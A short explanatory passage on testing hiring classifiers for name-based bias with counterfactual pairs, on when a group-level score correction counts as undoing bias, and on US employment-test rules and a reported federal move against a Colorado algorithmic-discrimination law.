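Counterfactual pairs can sometimes show whether a correction by group undoes a bias or introduces a preference. If changing only the name lowers an applicant's logit by 0.3, adding 0.3 back undoes the name's effect, so it is hard to call the correction a preference. If changing the name has no effect, the correction is harder to defend as undoing a bias, although the classifier may still be using a proxy for the group that the change left intact. A single correction for the whole group is also imprecise, because the name may affect some applications more than others.

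The US rule on employment tests does not distinguish between these cases, so an employer who adjusts scores by race risks breaking it even with clear evidence of the first kind. The wider dispute continues. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.
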